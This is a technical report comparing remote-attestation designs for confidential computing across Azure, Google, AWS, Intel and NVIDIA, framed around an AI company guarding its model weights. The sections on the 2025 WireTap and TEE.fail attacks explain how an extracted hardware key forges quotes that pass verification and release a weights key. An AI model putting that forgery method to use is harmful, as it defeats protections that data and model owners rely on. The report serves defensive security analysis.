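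The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of entries in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry would change the root. A receipt contains the neighboring hashes along the path from one entry to the root, about 20 for a log with a million entries. Microsoft tells verifiers to recompute the root from these hashes and check the log's signature on it, instead of accepting a root that the service sends.

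A customer can now take MRENCLAVE from the quote in Azure Attestation's certificate and look for a matching log entry. This is much stronger than checking MRSIGNER because MRENCLAVE identifies one build, so an unlogged version for one customer would fail the check.

Microsoft describes the benefit as "detection over prevention". Someone who stole Microsoft's code-signing key could still sign malicious software, but anyone watching the log could see the unexpected entry. For model weights, detection may come too late, since nobody can recall a decryption key once an attacker has it. A key service could refuse tokens from any verifier whose measurement isn't in the log, and wait a few days before accepting a new entry so that others have time to object.

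For Azure Attestation, though, the commit hash identifies source code that most customers can't read. The log entry would make it harder for Microsoft to show an auditor different code later, but it wouldn't let the public confirm that this code produces the logged measurement. The reproducible builds in Russinovich's plan would help only people who have the source.

#### The log also runs in a TEE

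The log's software runs on AMD SEV-SNP machines, so the same question arises. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker who broke the TEE could show customers one version of the log and auditors another. A dishonest operator could also restart the log from an earlier point and drop the later entries. Microsoft advises customers to keep their receipts and check that the current log still contains the entries they cover. This check helps because old receipts remain evidence even if the TEE fails.

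The security company IOActive reviewed the log for Microsoft between April 28 and June 13, 2025. IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) reports four findings, of which only one affected security. A typo in the function that checks AMD attestation reports kept the software from validating the evidence completely. Microsoft fixed the error. The log is meant to make other verifiers trustworthy, but its own verifier had this bug, which IOActive could find only because the log's software is open source.

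Microsoft's summary slightly overstates the review by saying it confirmed that the service "met its security commitments". IOActive confirmed the claims about design and code, but didn't evaluate those that depend on a real production deployment. The hardware and the log's initial setup were out of scope. Someone who set up the log with a compromised TEE and altered software could make malicious changes later, and IOActive concluded that "some level of trust is necessary".

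### The key-extraction attacks of 2025

All of these proofs depend on attestation keys staying inside the hardware. In the fall of 2025, researchers published two attacks that extracted keys from processors by observing traffic to and from memory. Both require physical access to the machine.

The first, WireTap, appeared on September 30 and worked against SGX on Intel servers with DDR4 memory. The attack takes under $1,000 in hardware and under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. With the stolen key, the researchers forged SGX quotes that Intel's own verification library accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks, including the test network of Secret Network, whose developer also makes SecretVM. A machine with forged evidence joined that test network and received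 its secret seed.

TEE.fail followed on October 28 and extended the method to newer DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between the processor and memory to record the traffic. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors, according to CyberInsider. On Intel machines, they recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that signs a machine's quotes. Anyone with the Provisioning Certification Key can produce valid evidence for an SGX enclave or a TDX confidential VM that doesn't exist.

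The researchers also extracted cryptographic keys from AMD SEV-SNP. Some of the attestation keys they obtained came from what they called "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), so a policy requiring current firmware would not have excluded those machines.

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's GPU protection, because an attacker who can forge the VM's measurement can combine the forgery with a genuine GPU report. The researchers showed that AI workloads could then run without any TEE protection and still pass attestation.

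AMD and Intel replied that such physical attacks were outside the scope of their protections, and AMD said it planned no mitigation. But the operator of a rented server has physical access to it, and the TEE is supposed to keep the operator out.

#### Why the verifier accepts a forged quote

An attacker who has extracted a key from an Intel server could use it to obtain the key to the AI company's weights. The attacker writes a quote that contains the measurement of the company's approved VM, the company's nonce and the attacker's own public key, then signs it with the extracted key. Trust Authority issues a token because the certificate is genuine, the signature is valid, the nonce is correct, the firmware is current and the measurement satisfies the company's policy. The company's key service then encrypts the weights key to the attacker's public key.

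Trust Authority is working correctly here, and it has no basis for rejecting the quote until Intel revokes the stolen key. (AMD would have to revoke a whole product line.) Intel must first learn that the key was stolen and which machine it came from, and a thief has good reason to hide the theft. The company can reduce the risk by accepting only machines it knows, but that doesn't help if the operator extracts the key from the server the company is renting.

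#### The verifier's own proof

An attacker with a stolen Intel key could also fake the verifier. They could forge a quote with Azure Attestation's measurements and a hash of their own signing key, then put the quote in a self-signed certificate. All four of Microsoft's checks would pass. The stolen key could come from any suitable SGX server, including one the attacker had bought, because customers have no list of the machines that run Azure Attestation.

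An outsider would still have to make relying parties accept the certificate, for example by taking over the address where Microsoft publishes its real certificates. The enclave is meant to exclude insiders, but an insider who already controlled that address would need only the stolen key.

At Intel, a forged quote might let an insider register a fake microservice. Intel releases protected assets only to instances that meet its TEE policy, and the fake would appear to meet it. If the fake obtained those assets and helped produce tokens, Faithful Verification could later report it as faithful. The demonstrations described above didn't target a hosted verifier's own servers, so both scenarios are inferences from what the stolen keys allow.

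Public logs and reproducible builds don't prevent this, because the attacker copies the measurement of the honest program. The log is also vulnerable. Microsoft's claim that any compromise of the TEE platform beneath it "is detectable through TEE attestation" seems too strong after TEE.fail. If someone with physical access extracted the log's receipt-signing key, the machine would still have the approved software and current firmware, and its attestation would look normal. Customers who compared receipts might notice a conflicting entry, but only if the attacker had shown them different histories.

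## Cloud providers that run the machine and also verify it

On Azure or Google Cloud, one company can supply the host, the VM's firmware, the reference values, the verifier, the identity system and the key store. When it does, the customer has to take that company's word that confidential computing protects them from it. Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the company that runs the server, and *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, 2024) quotes an industry promise that it allows the "removal of even the cloud provider from the Trusted Computing Base".

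An outside verifier, the obvious remedy, replaces only one of those six things, so how much it helps depends on what the other five still allow.

### A test for any design

One way to compare designs is to name the smallest set of parties that could make the relying party accept a false result while everyone else stayed honest and competent. In the AI company's case, a result is false if the key service releases the weights key to a machine that isn't protected or to software that the company wouldn't have approved. The test has four steps:

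1. List everything the key service checks before it releases the key.
2. For each check, list who could make it pass falsely.
3. Find the smallest group that could get through all the checks.
4. Add anyone who could skip the checks, for instance because they already hold the key.

Safety engineers call these groups minimal cut sets. A design can have several, and a change that removes one may create another.

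The table treats each company as a single party, and its entries apply when the AI company has written a sound policy and can trust its own administrators. They are inferences from the documented trust chains, not accounts of real attacks.

| Design | Who could do it alone | How |
|---|---|---|
| Azure VM, Azure Attestation, Key Vault | Microsoft | Sign a false token, approve a harmful paravisor, or release the key without a valid token |
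| Azure VM, Intel Trust Authority, the AI company's own key service | Microsoft | Approve a harmful paravisor, or extract a hardware key from the server |
| | Intel | Sign a false token, or certify a false hardware key |
| Confidential Space, Google Cloud Attestation, Google's key store | Google | Sign a false token, endorse harmful firmware, or release the key without a valid token |
| Rented GPU server, separate tokens from Intel and NVIDIA, the AI company's own key service | Intel | Falsify the CPU result and pair it with a genuine GPU |
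| | NVIDIA | Falsify the GPU result, or endorse harmful GPU firmware |
| | The server's operator | Extract a hardware key and pair the forged CPU evidence with a genuine GPU |

In the all-Microsoft design, the chip maker, AMD, probably couldn't carry out an attack alone. If AMD certified a false key, Azure Attestation could issue a genuine token for forged evidence. But Key Vault also checks the access credential of the company's VM, so AMD would need help from someone who had that credential.

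The second design requires a VM with an Intel processor, because Intel's regular service doesn't appraise AMD machines. Microsoft can no longer sign the token or hand over the key, but it still writes the paravisor, which can read the key once it reaches the VM. Checking the launch measurement won't reveal a flaw that was in the paravisor from the start. Microsoft also has physical access to the server, and Intel's verifier would accept evidence forged with a key extracted from that server.

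Intel can now cause a false pass alone, so the number of companies that could do so has risen from one to two. The company still benefits because Microsoft would now have to ship altered code or attack a server, which is harder than signing one false statement. The company could also require tokens from both verifiers for the same public key, so that someone who had stolen only Intel's token-signing key would fail.

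Google can defeat Confidential Space's protections by itself. On an AMD SEV machine, it could do so without interfering with AMD's hardware, because Google's own software produces the evidence. But in the earlier example, the AI company can't get the bank's records by itself, even though it operates the VM. Eisoldt and colleagues observe that partners in joint drug development or anti-money-laundering work often worry mainly about each other and regard the cloud as neutral. Relying on Google alone may suit such partners well.

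One company would be enough to defeat the GPU server's protections, even though the key service requires tokens from both Intel and NVIDIA, because the tokens cover different components. Someone who could forge the CPU result could run any software and attach a real GPU, which NVIDIA would honestly approve. NVIDIA could likewise endorse harmful GPU firmware while Intel honestly approved the VM, although NVIDIA would probably need the operator's help to collect the weights. Requiring two verifiers makes collusion necessary only when both check the same component.

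Developers are working on a standard way to merge such results. FOSDEM's *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes open-source software that lets several verifiers produce a combined verdict. Whoever combines the results could falsify them, as Intel could with its composite token, unless the relying party also receives and checks the original signatures.

### What a separate verifier stops

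A false result is more likely to come from a dishonest employee, an intruder, a government order or a mistake than from the company acting as a whole. A separate verifier helps with some of these more than others.

An outside verifier adds little protection against most insiders. Both it and Azure Attestation should reject a VM that an Azure administrator started with a modified paravisor. An outside verifier would help if an insider could tamper with Azure Attestation itself, but the enclave Azure Attestation runs in is supposed to prevent that. It wouldn't stop a developer who slipped a flaw into the approved paravisor or a technician who physically attacked the server.

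The strongest argument for separating the verifier from the cloud provider is that it limits the damage if one service is compromised. If an intruder stole the signing key of Microsoft's verifier, a key service that accepted only Intel's tokens would be unaffected. The key service also has to be outside Azure, because an intruder who controlled Azure's key store wouldn't need a token to get the keys.

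Legal orders make the location of the key especially important. Eisoldt and colleagues point to the US CLOUD Act, under which the authorities can compel a provider to disclose data on its servers in any country. If the AI company keeps the key elsewhere, the provider has no key to disclose. A government would have to force the provider to alter the paravisor or attack its own server, which is a much bigger demand. Changing only the verifier gives less protection, because Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies and the US government can give orders to any of them.

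A new verifier introduces honest errors of its own. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's hosted verifier, and IOActive found one in the software behind Microsoft's log. Requiring two verifiers to agree would catch a mistake that only one of them made, but not a mistake in reference values that both had taken from the cloud provider.

A company that can move only the verifier or the key out of the cloud is therefore probably better off moving the key. Microsoft would still hold the key if the company only switched to Intel's verifier. If the company moved only the key, Microsoft would have to sign a false token to get it, and the company could keep that token as evidence. Microsoft's statements about outside verifiers also conflict, so leaving the key in Key Vault may rule out Intel's verifier.

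### The clouds' reply

Cloud providers have a reasonable case for doing the verification themselves. Microsoft runs Azure's verifier in an enclave and offers it free with a service-level agreement, and outside consultants have reviewed parts of Google's system. A provider that controls both the firmware and its reference values can also fix a flaw across its fleet and update those values at the same time. Customers who keep their own reference values have to approve every update, and some will do so late.

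Customers also make mistakes when they write their own checks. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, describes checking security options and firmware versions as tedious, error-prone work for experts. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a customer who verifies the hardware's signature and the firmware's measurement but not the operating system, which an attacker has replaced. The malicious system requests a report from the processor containing a hash of the attacker's public key. The report is genuine and both checks pass, so the customer opens an encrypted connection to the attacker, whose own computer doesn't need a TEE.

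Providers can also confirm where a machine is, which chip makers can't. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second root of trust, such as a TPM belonging to the data center's owner, to tie a confidential VM to a known site. Someone who had extracted a key from a server at home would also need the cloud's signature, so the smallest set of parties that could forge an attestation would grow from one to two. The proposal assumes that a provider wouldn't attack its own servers, because discovery would ruin its reputation.

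These are good arguments for having an expert run the verifier, but the expert doesn't have to be the company that runs the machine. Intel's service spares customers much of the same work, and Rao's *Intel Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability* presents the separation of the two roles as the service's main principle. Cloud providers have partly accepted this. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers in healthcare and blockchain services may need "separation of duties" between the infrastructure provider and the attestation provider, and it added Intel's verifier for them. Microsoft's Russinovich has also welcomed the choice of verifiers, in a statement that Intel publishes.

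The argument from reputation is weaker. A company that expects to be caught cheating has a strong reason not to cheat, but an employee acting alone may not care about the company's reputation, and a secret government order can override the company's interests. Patching is a better argument, but it concerns who maintains the firmware, not who signs the verdict. Customers who let Intel automatically import Google's new reference values keep the convenience of uniform patching, but they still have to trust those values.

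Advocates of separating the verifier from the cloud provider can also overstate their case. Scopelliti and colleagues rank attestation by how much of a VM it covers: a genuine TEE (level 1), the firmware (2), the kernel (3), and the operating system and applications (4). In March 2024 they tested AMD SEV-SNP machines at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer who trusted the provider could reach level 4 on all three. Without that trust, the customer reached level 2 at Amazon and level 1 at Google. At Microsoft the customer reached level 0, because the stored hardware report couldn't include a fresh nonce.

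A third-party verifier can't raise those levels, because it receives the same evidence and depends on the same closed firmware. Scopelliti and colleagues suggest starting the VM on the customer's own hardware, so that the customer controls the whole startup, and then moving the running VM into the cloud's TEE. AMD's and Intel's designs allow this, but no cloud supported it when the paper was written.

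### Amazon's approach

Amazon has no equivalent of Azure Attestation. Its main route uses the Nitro System, a combination of Amazon's own hardware and a small hypervisor, and its key service evaluates the evidence directly. In September 2025 AWS (2025) extended this from Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated VMs attached to a customer's main one, to ordinary virtual servers. For the AI company, a key release would work roughly like this:

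1. The company builds a machine image, and the build tools calculate its expected measurements.
2. The company puts those measurements into the policy for its key in AWS Key Management Service (KMS).
3. The running server requests an attestation document containing its public key. The NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM, generates the document, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs it.
4. The server sends the document to KMS with a request to decrypt the weights key.
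5. KMS compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the weights key and encrypts the result to the server's public key.

NCC Group's consultants were able to use Google's token elsewhere, but Amazon's system has no separate token to steal. A copied attestation document is of little use because only the server can decrypt the reply. However, Amazon alone could falsify every step, because it designs the hardware, signs the evidence, evaluates it and stores the key. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider.

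Customers also can't use the evidence to detect changes to Amazon's own code. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the registers PCR0 and PCR1, which normally hold measurements of the initial boot code, always contain constant values so that AWS can update that code safely. Customers check other registers, mainly PCR4 for the boot program and PCR12 for its command line. None of the listed registers covers the hypervisor that signs the attestation document.

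Amazon doesn't present attestation as protection against Amazon. It argues in AWS's *Confidential computing* that every Nitro server already excludes its staff, because the system has no mechanism for them to log in or read a customer's memory. Enclaves are mainly meant to protect data from the customer's own users and software. Attestation shows customers that they are running their own approved image, which Amazon can reasonably check itself. A customer that wants proof that Amazon can't access its data needs other assurances.

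These include contract terms and an outside review. According to Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to do an architecture review focused on specific security claims. AWS (2026) reports that the review affirmed all of them. An architecture review can find design flaws, but it can't show what a particular server is running today.

Amazon has since proved mathematically that a small component on servers with its Graviton5 processors prevents anyone unauthorized from reading or changing a VM's private data. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the component, which controls all access to customers' memory. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a VM, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. It is stronger evidence about the code than an ordinary audit, and Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source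 code and the proofs. To benefit fully, though, customers would need attestation to show that their server runs the proved version, and the documented registers don't show this.

Customers can also undo the protection by accident. According to AWS, the default policy for a KMS key allows decryption without attestation. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for mistakes, rates a missing attestation condition on a key meant for enclaves as high severity. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* explains that a debug enclave reports zeros for most of its measurements. If a developer puts those zeros into a policy for testing and leaves them there, any debug enclave with permission to use the key can decrypt the data.

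A company can keep its key outside AWS, but AWS notes that the company must then build its own system for validating the attestation documents. This design doesn't use KMS, but Amazon still signs the documents.

#### Hardware reports from AMD machines

Amazon's second route does involve another company, AMD. Customers can rent servers with AMD SEV-SNP and get reports directly from the processor. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, the processor signs the report with the chip's own key on a dedicated machine and with Amazon's versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK) on a shared one. The customer then verifies the report, for example with the open-source tool snpguest.

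Amazon publishes the source code of these VMs' firmware. Scopelliti and colleagues rebuilt the firmware and got the same measurement as the one in the AMD hardware report. They couldn't do this for Microsoft's or Google's firmware. But the report doesn't cover the operating system. Eisoldt and colleagues found that a closed-source Amazon tool modifies customers' images before launch, and that the NitroTPM, which could measure the modified image, runs outside the protected VM. Amazon could therefore change the kernel without changing the AMD report.

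Amazon's guide also doesn't give instructions for a full appraisal. Customers who follow it check the certificates and the report's signature. The guide mentions that they can use the launch measurement, but no step compares it with a reference value. Customers also run the commands on the server being checked. A compromised server could fake the output, so the AI company should send the report to its own key service and check it there.

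### The FOSDEM comparison

Suzaki (2026) compared attestation on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Japanese provider Sakura in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, presented at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference in Brussels. Suzaki and a collaborator wrote sample programs for each provider. The results for AMD SEV-SNP show how much a provider can change even when the processor technology is the same.

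| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | Sakura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key that signs the report | VLEK | VCEK | VCEK | VCEK |
| Where the VM gets the report | AMD's interface | The vTPM | AMD's interface | AMD's interface |
| Secure boot | Hard to set up, because it requires the customer to set keys | The customer can change it | Fixed once the VM exists | Unavailable on confidential VMs |
| Keys stored in the vTPM after a restart | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
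| Privilege level in the report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Azure's entry in the last row puzzled Suzaki because Microsoft says the guest operating system runs at level 2. The likely explanation is that Azure's paravisor, which runs at level 0, requests the report and stores it for the guest.

Suzaki compared Intel TDX on Azure and Google. TDX has four registers for measurements taken as the VM starts. On Google, the first three contained values, including measurements of the kernel and its settings. On Azure, all four contained only zeros, and Azure didn't provide the event log that usually accompanies them. An outside verifier such as Intel's can therefore get a hardware-signed kernel measurement on Google, though Google's closed firmware helps record it. On Azure, the verifier has to get the kernel measurement from the paravisor's vTPM.

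Suzaki also found that Azure Attestation and an open-source tool reported the same launch measurement in opposite byte orders. A company that copied the value from one and compared it with the other's would reject a healthy VM. Suzaki warns that such differences could make it hard to move a workload between clouds, even on identical CPUs. In all these systems, the CPU's evidence proved that the VM was running on confidential hardware, but it didn't show whether secure boot was on or the disk was encrypted.

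### What regulators and standards bodies recommend

*Verifier Governance* (2025), guidance from the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, warns that customers may not be fully protected from a malicious cloud provider that also runs the verifier. It suggests a separate verifier isolated from the provider, a decentralized one, or continuous monitoring and auditing of the provider's service. It recommends but does not require isolation between the customer and the verifier service. Its requirements include tamper-evident logs that record each policy change, who approved it and which policy the verifier used for each decision. Such logs would help with an investigation regardless of which company ran the verifier.

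In Germany, gematik sets rules for digital health systems such as electronic patient records. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, it requires "provider exclusion" in several of them, meaning the infrastructure provider must be technically unable to reach the cryptographic keys or build profiles of users. The rule doesn't specify who runs the verifier, but it is hard to reconcile with their finding that every cloud product they studied required some trust in the provider.

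ANSSI goes furthest, advising customers who don't trust the cloud provider to use a separate service for releasing secrets, or to run one themselves. Its reference design puts the verifier inside that service. It doesn't help customers to bring their own key to the provider's key store, because they still have to trust the provider to use it properly. ANSSI also argues that users can never meaningfully attest services that a cloud provider runs in its own enclaves. "Never" seems too strong for Azure Attestation, because its quote and public log let outsiders do some checking, although only government customers can read its code.

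ANSSI advises against relying on confidential computing when the provider may be hostile, even with a separate verifier and key service, because there are too many known attacks. It tells customers in that position to find a provider they trust or to use dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access.

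## Outages, latency and the caching of attestation data

A separate verifier gives the AI company some protection from its cloud provider, but it also has to be working when a server asks for the weights key. Once the server has the key, it can usually carry on without the verifier, because the decrypted weights are already in protected memory. The main effect of an outage is therefore that servers can't start.

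### When a server needs a live answer

A server may need an answer from a verifier on four occasions:

- It boots. An Azure confidential VM with an encrypted disk contacts Azure Attestation at every boot and doesn't start without a successful result, unless it uses Microsoft's new preview of local sealing.
- It asks for the weights key. The key service needs either a new result or a token that hasn't expired.
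- Its token runs out. A training job in Google's Confidential Space that reads encrypted records throughout its run could lose access to them about an hour into an outage.
- The company adds servers. Each new server has to boot and get the key, and hundreds may do so within a few minutes.

An outage does the most damage when many servers have to restart at once, for example after a power cut or an urgent firmware update. A company could run its servers for months without noticing how much they depend on a verifier, then find that none of them can restart.

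If the verifier doesn't answer, the key service can fail closed by withholding the key, which keeps the weights safe but leaves the model offline. Or it can fail open by releasing the key anyway, which keeps the model running, possibly on machines that nobody has verified. A verifier can also fail open on a single check, for instance by treating a missing revocation response as "good".

Failing open is dangerous because an attacker can cause the failure. If the VM contacts the verifier itself, the server's operator carries that traffic and can block it. If the key service then released the key anyway, the operator could bypass attestation by cutting the connection. A company guarding model weights should therefore fail closed, although anyone who can block or overload the verifier can then keep new servers from starting.

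### Published service levels

A service-level agreement (SLA) states how much of the time a provider commits to keeping a service working, and what the customer gets if it doesn't. Of the five companies, only NVIDIA appears to have a current figure for attestation itself. Its target is 99% availability each month, and it applies only to customers with a commercial license from NVIDIA (NVIDIA, 2025).

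Microsoft has advertised Azure Attestation as a free service with an SLA. But the December 2025 edition of its *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services* (Microsoft, 2025) does not list the service, and it excludes anything that Microsoft provides free. Microsoft now offers a December 2026 edition, which may have changed this. Google Cloud lists SLAs for its key management service and its virtual machines, but not for Google Cloud Attestation or Confidential Space.

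When Trust Authority was new, Intel advertised uptime of at least 99.95%. The customer agreement from Intel (2025) doesn't include an uptime figure. It provides the service "AS IS", allows Intel to change it without notice and limits each side's liability to $25,000 in most cases. The terms for the Provisioning Certification Service (PCS), from Intel (2023), are similar, with a limit of $100 or six months' fees. AMD doesn't appear to publish an uptime target for its Key Distribution Service (KDS).

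| Service | Monthly target | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's attestation services | 99% | 7.2 hours |
| Intel Trust Authority | None in the 2025 agreement | No limit |
| Intel's PCS | None | No limit |
| AMD's KDS | Apparently none | No limit |
| Azure Attestation | None in the December 2025 SLA | No limit |
| Google Cloud Attestation | None in Google's list | No limit |
| Azure Key Vault | 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
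| Azure Managed HSM | 99.9%, or 99.99% if replicated across regions | 43 minutes, or 4.3 minutes |
| Google Cloud's key management service | 99.95% for direct calls from an application, 99.99% for calls by a service account | 22 minutes, or 4.3 minutes |

The key stores have much higher availability targets than the verifiers whose results determine whether a key can be released. This doesn't prove the verifiers are less reliable. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* describes SLAs as "engineering signals, not strict availability guarantees", and a service without one may still have good backup systems.

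Azure Attestation runs in pairs of regions. If one region fails, Microsoft redirects the failed region's web address to the other region, which continues to answer attestation requests. Existing connections fail with errors or timeouts, so clients have to reconnect. Customers can't create new attestation providers in the failed region until it recovers.

NVIDIA's 99% availability figure is also weaker than it looks. NVIDIA counts the service as available when a health endpoint (a web address that reports the service's condition) gives a "non-500 response", meaning one that isn't a server error. This may not show whether the service can appraise a GPU, and the definition sets no limit on response time.

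NVIDIA also excludes interruptions shorter than 15 minutes from its availability calculation. Read literally, this rule would give a service that went down for 14 minutes of every hour a measured availability of 100%, even though it was unavailable 23% of the time. The calculation also leaves out planned and unplanned maintenance, denial-of-service attacks and failures of the internet's address system.

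If NVIDIA misses the target, the customer's only remedy is an extension of the subscription by the length of the interruption, rounded up to the next hour. The customer has to claim the extension within two months. NVIDIA aims to find a resolution for critical problems within 24 hours of classifying them as critical, which is more than three times the monthly downtime the target allows.

### How the figures combine

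A server that needs several services can start only when all of them are working. Microsoft's *Understand service-level agreements* calls the combined figure a composite SLA. If the services fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Suppose the AI company rents a GPU server from Google, uses Intel and NVIDIA as verifiers and keeps the weights key in Google's key store. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* gives 99.9% for most single machines, and Google Cloud gives 99.95% for an application's direct calls to the key store. With Intel's old figure of 99.95% and NVIDIA's 99%, the result is:

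0.999 × 0.9995 × 0.99 × 0.9995 ≈ 0.988

This allows about 8.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, 7.2 of which come from NVIDIA. Improving the key store to 99.99% would reduce the total by only about 17 minutes.

If the services were down for as long as these figures allow, a restart at a random time would have a 1.2% chance of failing. Over 100 restarts at widely separated times, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. The services may do much better, or worse, because Intel no longer promises its figure and NVIDIA's excludes so much.

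A second verifier can make the key service more or less available, depending on how the company uses it. If two independent verifiers for the same component are each available 99% of the time, a service that requires both can release keys 98.01% of the time, which means 14.3 hours of downtime a month. A service that accepts either stops only when both fail, so its expected downtime is 4.3 minutes a month, but an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. For model weights, it is usually better to require both and accept the delays. With GPUs, a second verifier gives less protection against outages because it also needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

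### When Intel has to wait for NVIDIA

A failure at one company can also prevent another's verifier from issuing a token. Intel's composite attestation needs NVIDIA's result for the GPUs, so Intel issues no token if NVIDIA's service is down, times out or responds erratically, even if the CPU has passed.

A slow response can have the same effect. Intel's nonce lasts 120 seconds. Suppose the evidence reaches Intel ten seconds after the key service fetches the nonce. NVIDIA could take two seconds to reply and leave plenty of time, but if it took two minutes, the nonce would expire before the attestation was complete.

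Intel recommends that client software retry after such failures. If the nonce has expired, the client has to get a new one and collect new evidence from the CPU and the GPUs, because the old evidence contains the expired nonce. The client should also wait a little longer after each failure and partly randomize the wait, so that hundreds of servers don't retry at the same moment and overload the service as it recovers.

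Calling Intel and NVIDIA separately would let the CPU result arrive during an NVIDIA outage, but the key service would still have to wait for the GPU result. In Intel's samples, a token expires after five minutes, so a longer wait would require attesting the CPU again.

### API keys and rate limits

Rate limits can cause a service to reject requests even when it is working. Intel limits requests to Trust Authority to 1,000 every five minutes, after which customers may get a rate-limit error. The pilot environment, which customers need for AMD machines, allows two requests per second.

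Each attestation in the background-check pattern takes two requests, one for the nonce and one for the appraisal. If the limit of 1,000 requests every five minutes covers a company's whole account, the company can attest 500 servers in that time. To restart 2,000 servers, it would have to spread them over four five-minute periods, so the last group would start about 15 minutes after the first. Its key service shouldn't request all the nonces at the beginning, because the first 1,000 could reach the limit and would expire before the company could send any evidence.

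NVIDIA's rules have been less clear. NVIDIA announced that it would require API keys for its attestation, reference-value and revocation services from August 15, 2025. In the same notice, it said that requests without a key would become much slower after that date, which suggests that it would still accept them. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* still described setting up a key as optional, but warned that NVIDIA would require one for production use in the future. In June 2026, Intel warned that NVIDIA might throttle requests without a key and didn't guarantee their availability.

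A company that skips the NVIDIA key gets slower service and could lose access when NVIDIA begins to enforce the key requirement. For a composite attestation, the company has to include its key in the request to Intel, which forwards it. The key is another secret the company has to protect and replace.

Rate limits apply to collateral too. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, each customer with an API key for the PCS has a separate limit, while all anonymous users share one. A verifier without a key could therefore fail because other anonymous users had sent too many requests.

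### Outages and response times on record

One well-documented outage began on the server and didn't involve a hosted verifier. *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (Phala, 2025) describes how Phala, which rents out confidential VMs, lost attestation on one of its machines for 201 minutes. Intel's quote generation service, which has to run on the same machine as the VMs, had failed. None of the VMs on that machine could get evidence, and Phala couldn't start new ones.

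The first error appeared in the log at 11:43 p.m. UTC, but nothing alerted Phala's engineers, who learned of the problem from a customer 71 minutes later. They found the cause at 2:43 a.m., three hours after the first error, and restarted the service, which was working again by 3:00. The log message, "No certificate data for this platform", was misleading. Phala traced the error to malformed requests that the service had sent to a certificate cache.

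Those 201 minutes amount to 0.47% of a 30-day month, so this outage alone would have used nearly half the downtime a 99% target allows. A better hosted verifier wouldn't have helped, because there was no evidence to send it.

NVIDIA's cloud platform, NGC, had problems for two hours and 40 minutes on June 10, 2025. The platform's status page lists NVIDIA's attestation, reference-value and revocation services separately, but the incident notices mention only "NGC services", so they don't establish whether attestation stopped. Users of AMD's KDS have also reported server errors in response to correctly formed certificate requests.

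Public measurements of response times are scarce, partly because Intel's terms restrict publishing them. Customers may not publish benchmarks of Trust Authority without Intel's written consent, and Intel also prohibits publishing information about the performance of the PCS. Microsoft gives Azure customers a ready-made log query for finding slow attestation requests, but it covers only their own requests.

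The AI company would therefore have to take its own measurements. It could time every step from the request for a nonce to the release of the key, and raise an alarm when the total approaches the nonce's 120-second limit. It could also run a test attestation on each host every few minutes, which would have revealed Phala's failure much sooner.

### What a company can store in advance

Storing collateral locally removes many of the live calls. The three manufacturers' data need different arrangements.

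#### Intel's caching service

Intel requires production systems to cache collateral instead of fetching it from the PCS each time they need it. It offers an open-source program, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS), that downloads the collateral and serves it to local machines. A company can run a copy on each server or one central copy for many servers, and the machine running the central copy doesn't need an Intel TDX processor.

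The server that produces a quote needs only its own certificate from the cache. The verifier needs the rest of Intel's collateral, which currently expires 30 days after download. If both have fresh copies, they can keep working through a PCS outage of several weeks.

New and altered machines are the exception, because Intel requires registration when a server first boots, when someone adds or replaces a processor, and after security updates to most of the platform's firmware. An Intel outage on the day of an urgent firmware update could therefore keep updated machines from proving their new state. The cache can also fail on its own or, as happened at Phala, receive requests it can't answer.

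#### AMD certificates on the host

A certificate for an AMD processor stays the same until the firmware version changes, so the server's operator can download it once and store it on the host. The host then supplies it to the VM along with the evidence. This is safe even if the operator is dishonest, because the operator can't forge AMD's signature and can only make attestation fail by withholding the certificate or supplying the wrong one.

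Trustee, an open-source verifier and key service, contacts the KDS only if the host hasn't supplied a certificate. *Fetch KDS cert logic fails on non-Milan machines* (deeglaze, 2024) reported a bug in this fallback. Trustee always requested a Milan certificate, so it failed on the newer Genoa and Turin processors. A team whose hosts had stored certificates wouldn't have noticed until one was missing. Companies should test such fallbacks by removing the stored certificate from a spare machine.

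The verifier has to get revocation lists from a source other than the host, because a host could supply an old list from before its key was revoked.

#### NVIDIA's Trust Outpost

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a program that stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA intends it for very large deployments, isolated networks and organizations that must keep their data in one country. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

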